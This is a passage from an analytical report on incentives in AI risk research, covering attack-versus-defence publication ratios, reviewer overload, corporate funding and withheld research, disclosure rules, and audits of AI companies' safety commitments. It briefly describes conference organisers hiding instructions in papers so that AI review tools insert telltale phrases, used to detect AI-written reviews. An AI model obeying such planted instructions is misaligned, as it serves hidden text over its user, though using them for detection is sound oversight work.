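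Zhang hand-classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field, most of them from leading security conferences. Excluding duplicates, the reviews cited 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Eleven of the 16 reviews cited more attacks than defences. In a further 15 surveys that allowed a comparison, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

The balance differed by type of venue:

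| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 to 1 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 to 1 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 to 1 |

All four major security conferences published more papers on attacks than on defences, by ratios of between 1.95 and 3.5 to 1. Several general AI conferences, including ICLR, published slightly more on defences. Computer vision conferences were an exception among the AI venues and published more on attacks, in one case by 17 to 1. Researchers in that field have long made tiny changes to images that cause a model to misidentify them.

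Zhang gives six explanations:

- Each new model gives researchers something new to attack, so novelty comes easily.
- An attack only has to work once, perhaps under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much less useful.
- A surprising failure makes a clear story for a paper. A claim that a defence withstood every attack its authors tried is less exciting, and the next paper may overturn it.
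- People who discover a flaw keep the credit after someone fixes it, whereas defences tend to look temporary.
- A university laboratory can often demonstrate an attack with ordinary equipment. Stopping it may require new hardware or changes to a commercial product.
- Companies use defences that they never publish.

Cost and company secrecy would keep published defences scarce even if universities rewarded both kinds of work equally. The other explanations concern what reviewers and colleagues value, and publication pressure would act through those preferences.

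Perhaps the field needs attacks first, because nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails, and defences built too early may protect against the wrong thing. Zhang accepts that this may hold for some newer topics, but replies that researchers have studied certain attacks for years, such as those that reveal whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Another attack paper on such a topic is probably worth less than a good defence. Zhang adds that the gap opened around 2016 and widened as the field grew, when a temporary phase of exploration should have been ending. This reply is weaker, because AI companies kept releasing new kinds of model during those years, so there were always new systems to explore.

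Others might say the shortage is in engineering, since many published defences never reach a product. Zhang partly agrees, and wants universities to reward turning defences into something organisations can use. But defences that exist only inside companies don't help outsiders learn what works.

A bigger problem for the headline ratio is that it depends on which papers 16 reviews cited. One review, on attacks against models whose inner workings are hidden, cited 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on mathematically guaranteed defences, cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before removing duplicates, the 16 reviews together cited 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. Leaving out the review of attacks would nearly remove the imbalance, lowering the ratio to 1.10, while leaving out the review of defences would raise it to 1.92. The review of defences may also explain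 much of the near balance at AI venues, because much of the research on guaranteed defences appears at AI conferences.

The counts also depend on the labels. Zhang counts tools that help people avoid facial recognition as attacks because they defeat an AI system, but someone worried about surveillance would call them protection.

The contrast between venues is the best evidence that professional norms play a part, since the two communities study similar systems but publish different mixtures of attack and defence papers. But authors choose where to submit. If people with attack papers prefer security conferences, the contrast would appear even if reviewers everywhere treated both kinds of paper alike. Comparing the acceptance rates of attack and defence papers of similar quality would help settle this. Someone could make that comparison at ICLR, which makes rejected submissions public.

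### Safety and ethics as separate camps

Academics who study AI risk also disagree about which risks to study. AI safety research usually concerns controlling very capable systems and preventing catastrophes, while AI ethics research concentrates on present harms, such as biased decisions, and on who is accountable for them. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

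Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword searches and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both. They then linked people who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

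Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, either safety or ethics. The two groups were also further apart in the co-author network than chance would suggest. Of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

Part of the 83.1% comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the topics of their papers, and used the same papers to link authors to each other. Two people who write a safety paper together both move towards the safety label, so co-authors tend to get the same label whatever they think of the other camp. The divide is also less complete than it looks from that figure, because about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

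Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps, and concluded that contact between the camps depends on a small elite. But the figure was 86.4% when the camp labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration is probably a feature of the whole network. A few prolific people connect almost everyone, including colleagues in the same camp.

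Incentives could explain this pattern, but Roytburg and Miller didn't test whether they do. They blame separate conferences, departments and sources of funding, and they mention that crossing between fields can hurt a researcher's career, though they did not measure this effect. People also tend to write papers with colleagues who share their training and methods, so any two neighbouring fields might show a similar divide. To show that career incentives keep the two groups apart, researchers would have to find that people who cross over are less likely to get jobs, grants or paper acceptances than similar people who stay in one field. Roytburg and Miller also propose that conferences create joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides, and this could double as a test. If collaboration rose in those sessions and then continued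 elsewhere, the old arrangements were probably part of the obstacle.

The study covers only collaboration, so it doesn't show whether the camps read and cite each other. Citation records could help answer that question, although publicity on social media may affect who gets cited.

### What overloaded reviewers can check

Submissions to ICLR rose by 68% between 2025 and 2026, while the number of reviewers listed on its fact sheet rose by 18%. About 18,000 people wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 meeting, or roughly four each.

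Some reviewers had AI write their reviews. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that AI probably wrote 21% of the reviews at one conference in 2025. In 2026, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, so that an AI tool would add telltale phrases to any review it wrote. According to argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post that mocks the exercise, the organisers flagged about 800 reviews by reviewers who were barred from using AI and rejected about 500 papers those reviewers had submitted.

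Authors took shortcuts as well. ICLR found that many submissions cited publications that did not exist. Software flagged suspicious references, at least three people looked at each flagged paper, and the conference rejected every confirmed case. Invented references are easier to confirm than flawed experiments. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of AI systems that carry out research, in which an auditor looked for hidden faults in the papers they produced. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time with the records of how the research was done as well. A volunteer reviewing four papers is unlikely to go through such records for each one.

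This suggests that acceptance at a conference is a weaker guarantee than outsiders may assume, though it doesn't show how many unsound papers on AI risk get through. ICLR points out that non-experts rely on peer review when they make policy and business decisions. Overload could also push researchers further towards studying attacks, because a hurried reviewer can see that an attack worked, but judging a defence means thinking of attacks that weren't tried. That is a guess, and testing it would require comparing reviews of both kinds of paper.

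### Proposed reforms

Conferences have started to limit submissions. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers. It also allowed each author only one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. In 2026, about 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though it described many of them as excellent.

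The cap of 20 can't have much effect on its own, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. If the unofficial figures are right, submissions roughly tripled under the new rules, although they might have risen even more without them. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, suspects that caps mainly change whose names appear on a paper. At ICLR in 2025, one person was an author of 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven. Minor contributors could take their names off to stay under a cap, and the team would still submit the paper. ICLR is worried that newcomers will do the opposite and add a qualified reviewer as an author who did none of the work.

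Another approach is to require authors to review papers. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because a field that grows by adding authors also adds potential reviewers. Many newcomers are also experienced, since about three-quarters of those who first posted a computer science preprint between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Zhong replies that forcing everyone to review produces rushed work from people who lack the time or the right expertise. A requirement could meet this objection if conferences matched reviewers to papers carefully and excused those who could not do the job.

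Zhong prefers to reward reviewers with points. An ordinary review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and an outstanding review three extra. Reviewers could spend five points to skip an assignment, 50 to get an extra expert opinion on a disputed paper of their own, or 100 to get free registration. Small penalties would apply to reviews that are careless but not bad enough to justify rejecting the reviewer's own papers. The weakness is that people who already chase publications may start chasing points as well.

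All these reforms concern the number of papers or the quality of reviews. They might help a thorough defence paper get a fairer review, but they don't make it quicker to write. The Chinese academics' appeal addresses the pressure more directly, because it concerns who gets a place. It will work only if supervisors choose a student with one thorough project over a student with four quick papers, and applicants can't easily see whether they do. Zhang doesn't say which rewards would bring more people into defence research.

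### What tenure protects

Academic freedom gives scholars a protection that few other people working on AI risk have. It is the principle that they may choose their questions and publish their conclusions without punishment from their university or government. Tenure supports it with a permanent job, which a university can usually end only for serious reasons such as misconduct or a financial emergency. A tenured professor should therefore be able to report that a popular model is dangerous, or that a well-known danger is exaggerated, without losing their salary.

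Tenure therefore largely removes one reason to give a false verdict. It doesn't guarantee that a conference will accept a paper, and it doesn't provide grants, computing power or access to a company's models. A professor who depends on a company for any of those last three can still lose them.

Researchers also usually have to spend years satisfying evaluators who count papers before they are free to ignore them. By then they have built their skills, collaborations and reputations around topics that yield publications easily, and some people who preferred questions that take longer to answer will have left academia.

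Publication pressure can affect even tenured professors' research, because doctoral students and temporary researchers run many of the experiments and need papers to get their next job. Suppose a tenured professor wants to spend four years on a defence that may fail. If it does, the professor may be disappointed, but a student who joined the project may have nothing to show an employer, so a considerate supervisor might choose a safer topic.

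### The work that nobody began

Some abandoned work leaves a record. ICLR keeps rejected papers public, and funders keep records of the applications they turn down. But there is usually no record of an idea that a student drops after one conversation with a supervisor.

Counts of attack and defence papers don't by themselves show how much publication pressure affects what researchers study. Suppose that 100 students in AI security each publish one paper. Forty want to study attacks and sixty want to study defences, but twenty of the sixty switch to attacks because they expect reviewers to demand too much of a defence. The field then produces 60 attack papers and 40 defence papers. Another field of 100 students, where sixty wanted to study attacks from the start and nobody switched, would produce the same counts.

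Someone could tell the two fields apart only by asking students what they wanted to study before they chose a topic, or by changing the reward and seeing who switched. A funder could offer four years of support for defence research to a random half of the eligible students and compare their choices with the other half's. This experiment would still miss research questions that none of the students had thought of.

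## Counts of papers: what company money changes in research

Technology companies pay for some academic research and do a great deal more research themselves. Counts of papers can show how much research companies fund and which subjects their own staff choose. It is harder to tell whether the money changes the answers, because that requires comparing company-backed and independent studies of the same question.

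### How much research companies pay for

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, by Gnewuch and colleagues, examined 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% acknowledged funding from a company, about half acknowledged only other funders, such as governments and charities, and 40% acknowledged none. The share with company funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

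The data end in 2022, so they don't cover what companies fund now. They also undercount, because authors sometimes forget to thank a funder, and companies may help by providing computing power, data or access to a model. An earlier study that Gnewuch and colleagues cite looked for any financial tie between authors and large technology companies. It found that 59% of papers about AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with such a tie.

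Other researchers cite company-funded papers more often:

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Share with high citation impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 12% |
| Government or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 2% |

The last column exaggerates the difference. Its percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which favours small groups. The h-index is the largest number n for which n of the group's papers have at least n citations each. Four papers with 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations have an h-index of 2, or 50% of the number of papers. Adding four more papers with the same citation counts raises the h-index only to 3, or 38%, though the papers are no worse. The median is a fairer measure, and the median company-funded paper gets about twice as many citations as the median paper with only government or non-profit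 money.

Companies may simply fund people who are already well known, and some of the papers they fund introduce software that many researchers then use and cite. Funding's correlation with citations is also only 0.133, so it explains less than 2% of the variation between papers (0.133 squared), not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and colleagues report.

Company-funded papers cite work of nearly the same age as papers with no funder do, on average 4.8 years old compared with 5.0. Papers in every group tended to cite their own group, and company-funded papers did so least, although the study's full title refers to "greater insularity".

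Companies also sponsor conferences. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) counted 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies between 2000 and 2024. Sponsorship grew sharply in machine learning and computer vision after 2015, while the theory of computation lost sponsors. Wang did not test whether sponsors affect which papers a conference accepts.

### What company researchers study

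In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared what companies and universities publish about the safety and reliability of generative AI. They collected 1,178 papers dating from January 2020 to March 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Company researchers concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

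Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of a larger set of generative AI papers for words connected with high-risk uses and behaviour. They found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Dividing their counts by each group's total output shows where the gap lies:

| Subject | University papers, per 1,000 | Company papers, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
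| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and related behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |

Companies published relatively little on medicine, misinformation and finance, but twice as much as universities on errors. The gap in medicine may have little to do with safety, since universities have medical schools whose staff write about medicine, and only about a quarter of the medical papers dealt with safety or reliability. Safety made up 16% of companies' total output, compared with 12% of universities'.

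A sensible division of labour could explain much of this. Alignment work suits companies because they have the unreleased models and the computing power to retrain them. Strauss and colleagues also attribute the focus partly to a belief, common among alignment researchers, that catastrophic risks from AI deserve priority. People can hold that belief without any financial reason.

Division of labour between companies and academics is a weaker explanation for the shortage of research on products in use. Companies hold the records of what people ask and how the models answer. Strauss and colleagues point out that these records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and that a company facing lawsuits has good economic reasons to withhold them. If companies were leaving this subject to academics because academics were better at it, they would want academics to have the data, with personal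 details removed. Protecting users' privacy makes sharing difficult, but it doesn't explain why companies publish so little of this research themselves.

### How companies can shape the evidence

Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe several ways a company can influence research without anyone inventing data. Most of their examples come from social media.

The simplest way for a company to influence research is to withhold an unwelcome result. In the late 1970s Exxon produced accurate predictions of global warming and chose not to disclose them. Technology companies are probably more likely than most to find evidence of harm, because their products record what users do. Their researchers usually need permission to publish, so outsiders tend to learn of withheld research only through leaks.

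Selective publication means releasing favourable findings and withholding the rest. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts. But the company had acted during a surge in hate speech that later subsided on other platforms too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published research by Facebook on measures that failed. Suppose that a company tries 20 useless measures and tests each at the usual threshold of 0.05. The chance that at least one appears to work is

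1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the company publishes only that one, every number in the paper can be correct and readers will still be misled.

Researchers can also design a study so that it is unlikely to find harm. Many experiments ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks, which may not undo depression or polarisation that developed over years. Other choices can make a remedy look better than it is. Twitter's study of crowd-sourced fact-checks measured how much less people shared a post after it received a fact-check, but most of the sharing had already happened by then. Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the 2020 election experiments and did not disclose them to readers of the resulting papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

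The choice of threshold also affects which results count as significant. The fall in votes for Donald Trump described earlier met the ordinary 0.05 threshold before a correction, but was not significant after it. Meta's researchers had relied on the ordinary threshold when they reported that Facebook increased voter turnout.

Selective funding can lead to industrial selection and can also draw attention to causes of a problem other than the company's product. Coca-Cola funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. Social media companies supported research on labels and reminders that discourage users from sharing false stories, which puts the responsibility on users instead of on the platform's design.

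Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for this pattern in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Papers by authors with company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. Selective funding would produce this result, but it could also happen if people who study individual users find it easier to work with companies. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the cause.

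Companies can also restrict access to data. Academics who joined a data-sharing scheme with Meta waited almost two years for the data. They had written several papers before they learned that the dataset left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but it had little incentive to be quick or careful. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

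### AI companies and their own researchers

Staff at three AI companies have reported new obstacles to publishing since the start of 2025. Most spoke anonymously, and the companies dispute or play down much of what they say.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, which had interviewed seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of research papers. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Three former researchers said it was most reluctant to release papers that could help competitors or that made its Gemini model look bad. DeepMind told the newspaper that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

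Withholding a paper on a new technique protects a company's commercial lead and might even slow a race between companies, but withholding one on a weakness in Gemini leaves Gemini's users less able to protect themselves.

Later that year Meta began requiring extra review of papers from FAIR, its fundamental AI research lab, as Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Some members of the lab objected. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise's *FAIR*.

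The allegations against OpenAI concern research on society rather than on its models. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a *WIRED* report in which four people said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope.

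In 2026 the *New York Times* reported further claims, which Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises. Anonymous sources said that Chris Lehane, who joined OpenAI in 2024 and whom Saunders describes as its lobbyist, had stopped or sidelined research on five subjects:

- AI's effects on the environment
- differences between men and women in their use of ChatGPT
- differences between cities and rural areas
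- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-term economic forecasts

Lehane replied on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." That preference is defensible for some subjects, such as the distant economic effects of a new technology, where forecasts are very uncertain. It is less convincing for the others, since counting who uses a product is clearly applied research. Nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found, so the report is evidence about which questions OpenAI drops, but not evidence that it hid a particular harm.

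OpenAI also supports outside economists. In 2026 it invited proposals on AI's economic effects through its *Economic Research Exchange*, and it chooses among them partly by how well they fit its priorities. Most funders do the same, but OpenAI also sells the product being studied.

Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which published research on users who regretted decisions they had handed over to its Claude model, and on junior engineers who understood their work less well after using Claude. Saunders also observes that publishing bad news is part of Anthropic's brand. Such papers show that a company is sometimes willing to publish unwelcome results, but outsiders can't work out what proportion it publishes without knowing how many it has.

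In an older case, from 2021, Google researcher Nicholas Carlini told hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had altered a paper on how language models can reveal their training data. According to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, the lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and made the authors remove the finding that models had leaked copyrighted content. Google denied trying to control the tone and said that the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately. That might explain removing a word like "breach", but it doesn't explain replacing "dangers", which is not a legal term.

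### What medicine and tobacco researchers can compare

Medical researchers have a better way to check for bias. They can compare the results of company studies with those of independent ones, because both often test the same kinds of treatment.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 other studies reported that a treatment worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The results on side effects were too uncertain to show whether the two groups differed.

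Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. So the difference probably came from things those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or never publishing a disappointing trial. Companies may also choose to test drugs that are more likely to work, which would explain part of the difference without any bias.

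The difference was far larger in research on tobacco. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Industry ties were the only factor that predicted a review's conclusion when the analysis also took account of its quality, topic, year and whether it had been peer reviewed.

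The reviews all covered published research on the same subject, so differences in access to data can't easily explain the gap. The counts don't show whether the money changed anyone's mind, since tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, a policymaker who read only those scientists' reviews would have got the wrong answer.

Research on AI risk has few pairs of company-funded and independent studies that can be compared directly. Two drug trials can test the same dose and measure the same outcome, but company and university papers on AI usually examine different models with different tests. Outsiders can't repeat a study of an unreleased model or private usage records, and a company may change or withdraw a model before anyone tries. Funding records are also unreliable, so the "independent" group would probably include papers with company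 backing.

A regulator could deliberately set up a comparison between company-funded and publicly funded research. It could choose, say, 50 questions about models already on sale, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. For each question, a company-funded team and a publicly funded team would get the same access and agree in advance to publish whatever they found. If the company-funded teams reported serious problems on 15 questions and the publicly funded teams on 25, AI research would have evidence like medicine's about how funding affects findings. The regulator would have to choose the questions because a company could avoid the most awkward ones.

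### What disclosure can do

For now, readers mostly have to rely on authors to say who supports them. Journals differ in how far back authors must look. *Nature* asks about the past three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five. A scientist whose grant from Google ended four and a half years ago would have to disclose it in *Science* but not in *Nature* or *PNAS*.

Reviewers at AI conferences usually don't know who wrote a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, requires authors to declare their funding and competing interests in the final version. Its template tells them to leave this out of the version reviewers see. Anonymity protects unknown authors from prejudice, but it also means that reviewers can't take a conflict of interest into account.

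Authors often don't follow disclosure rules. In a 2026 study of social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of the papers had company ties recent enough that the journal's policy required reporting them, but only 20% showed any sign of them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with recent company ties, and none of the published papers mentioned the editor's ties.

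The researchers counted a tie if an author had worked for one of four technology companies, received money from it or written a paper with its staff. Some scientists would not consider a single joint paper a conflict, so 49% may seem too high. However, public records missed a lot of funding. They showed only 14% of the years in which editors' CVs listed company funding.

Philosophers have been even less in the habit of disclosing industry ties, partly because companies used to have little interest in their work, but AI companies have begun to fund research on ethics. In July 2026 Cailin O'Connor, who also worked on the social media study, and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose such ties. About 170 people had signed it when they explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender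 2026).

Even philosophers with industry ties mostly accepted the principle and argued about how far it should go. Patrick Lin signed the letter but worried about the burden, since academics may not know who paid for every conference trip they have taken. Callender replied that paid travel was once a well-known way for drug companies to win over doctors. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, asked whether journals would next refuse to review industry-funded papers. Callender said the letter asked only for transparency, though he thinks breaking off ties is justified in special cases such as tobacco.

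Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, supports disclosure but argues that the letter overlooks a stronger bias in the opposite direction, because journals are more likely to publish articles that criticise AI and philosophers win grants by identifying ethical problems. He concludes that a few enthusiasts with company money would make the literature more balanced. Callender replies that a minority can still do great damage, as a handful of scientists did by casting doubt on climate change.

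Both may be right, because Kumar describes what philosophers publish and Callender describes what reaches politicians. Kumar gives no count to support his claim that most work on AI ethics is negative, but his point about careers fits the effects of publication pressure elsewhere. Academics who would gain from finding a problem with AI also have a conflict of interest, and no journal has a form for disclosing it.

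Disclosure helps readers decide which findings to check first, but not how much to discount a result. A bare statement that a company "supported" a study leaves out whether the company could stop its publication. Authors would help readers more by saying who chose the question, who controlled the data and who had to approve the text. In a 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals also share a database of conflicts of interest and punish authors who hide them, if necessary by retracting their papers.

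Even perfect disclosure covers only published research. Suppose a company runs ten studies of its chatbot, four of which find harm, and publishes the other six, fully disclosing who paid. Readers would see six honest papers and no sign of danger. A public register that listed every study before it began, like those for clinical trials, would show that four were missing. But an AI company often has the data before it plans a study, so it could look at the results first and register only the questions whose answers it liked.

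## Audits that score companies on their safety promises

Outsiders can, at least in principle, check a company's safety commitments by comparing what it promised with what it did. This is harder when a company withholds a study, because it has usually broken no promise. Several groups have scored companies on how well they keep their commitments. Their audits show which companies publish the most evidence of keeping their promises, but not whether the companies would have acted differently if they had promised nothing.

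### From a vague promise to a score

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and research the risks to society. The White House's three-page description of the commitments included no way to tell whether a company had kept them.

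Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies in three steps:

1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators. Each is an excerpt from the original wording that they treated as a yes-or-no question.
2. They searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.
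3. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so 76% suggests that many of the decisions were hard to make.

One indicator comes from the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The commitment includes "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", a way to spot employees who might steal or leak the weights. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence that each company had one. Anthropic got the point because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Amazon got nothing because the team found no evidence that applied to its Nova models. Anthropic had to show only that a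 programme existed, so readers can't tell from the point whether the programme is "robust".

A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators that it satisfied. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary but 23% in their detailed table. The figures differ because the table credits the software company Palantir with all three security indicators, while the summary lists it among 11 companies that satisfied none.

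### What a zero or a one means

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might have guarded its model weights well and told nobody, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A zero therefore means that the team found too little evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Adobe, for example, tested its Firefly image generator for weaknesses but got no point for internal testing, because it was unclear which risks the tests covered.

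Companies can't excuse every score of zero by citing secrecy. At least one company published enough to satisfy each of the security indicators, so some disclosure was possible. Eight companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws in AI systems, and a reward scheme can hardly work if outsiders don't know about it.

Some points were easy to earn. Anthropic got four points for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them, although it made no models that produce either. Half of the companies were in the same position. If this commitment were left out, the average score would fall from 53% to about 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms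 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Even a well-earned point doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To isolate the effect of signing, they would need to know what each company did before it signed and how similar companies that never signed behaved over the same period. They recommend that companies publicly report what they did to meet each commitment, for instance after six months, partly to show whether signing made a difference.

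### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year on their overall safety practices. The summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also used news reports and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

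Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers preventing catastrophes such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The best grade in that area was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

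The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. This finding is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. Some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A promise to pause only if rivals do is easier to keep, but it does little good if every company waits for another to stop first.

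The grades are harder to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of Bs and Ds. Small changes in grade may also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between editions, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

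One objection to the index is that the institute producing it also campaigns for AI regulation, and harsh grades help make the case for that campaign. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition, appears on the institute's website alongside news of its multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation.

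The institute openly seeks to put pressure on companies' reputations, and it chooses outsiders to do the grading. A less worried panel might well have given higher grades, especially for existential safety, but that area has less effect on the companies' ranking. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five areas leaves the ranking unchanged, except that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai.

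Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, so the businesses that use it can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The objection is partly right, because a company can't monitor or switch off copies of a model that run on other people's computers. But it can test the model before release and publish the results. Testing matters more for an open model, since the company can't recall it if someone later finds a danger.

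Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half of the companies had answered it. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. The responses suggest that some companies care about their grades, but they don't show that any company has become safer.

### What published safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies signed later. The companies also promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

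The frameworks were due by the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. By the end of the year, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as having broken their promise. Six of these, including Mistral, had published no framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had written a framework for AI that runs on devices.

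A company can publish a safety framework that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with only 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

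Young companies will score badly against industries with decades of practice, so Stelling and colleagues also compared the companies with one another. A hypothetical company that matched the best score on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore promise much more just by adopting what others have already promised. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so all of them scored zero on that criterion.

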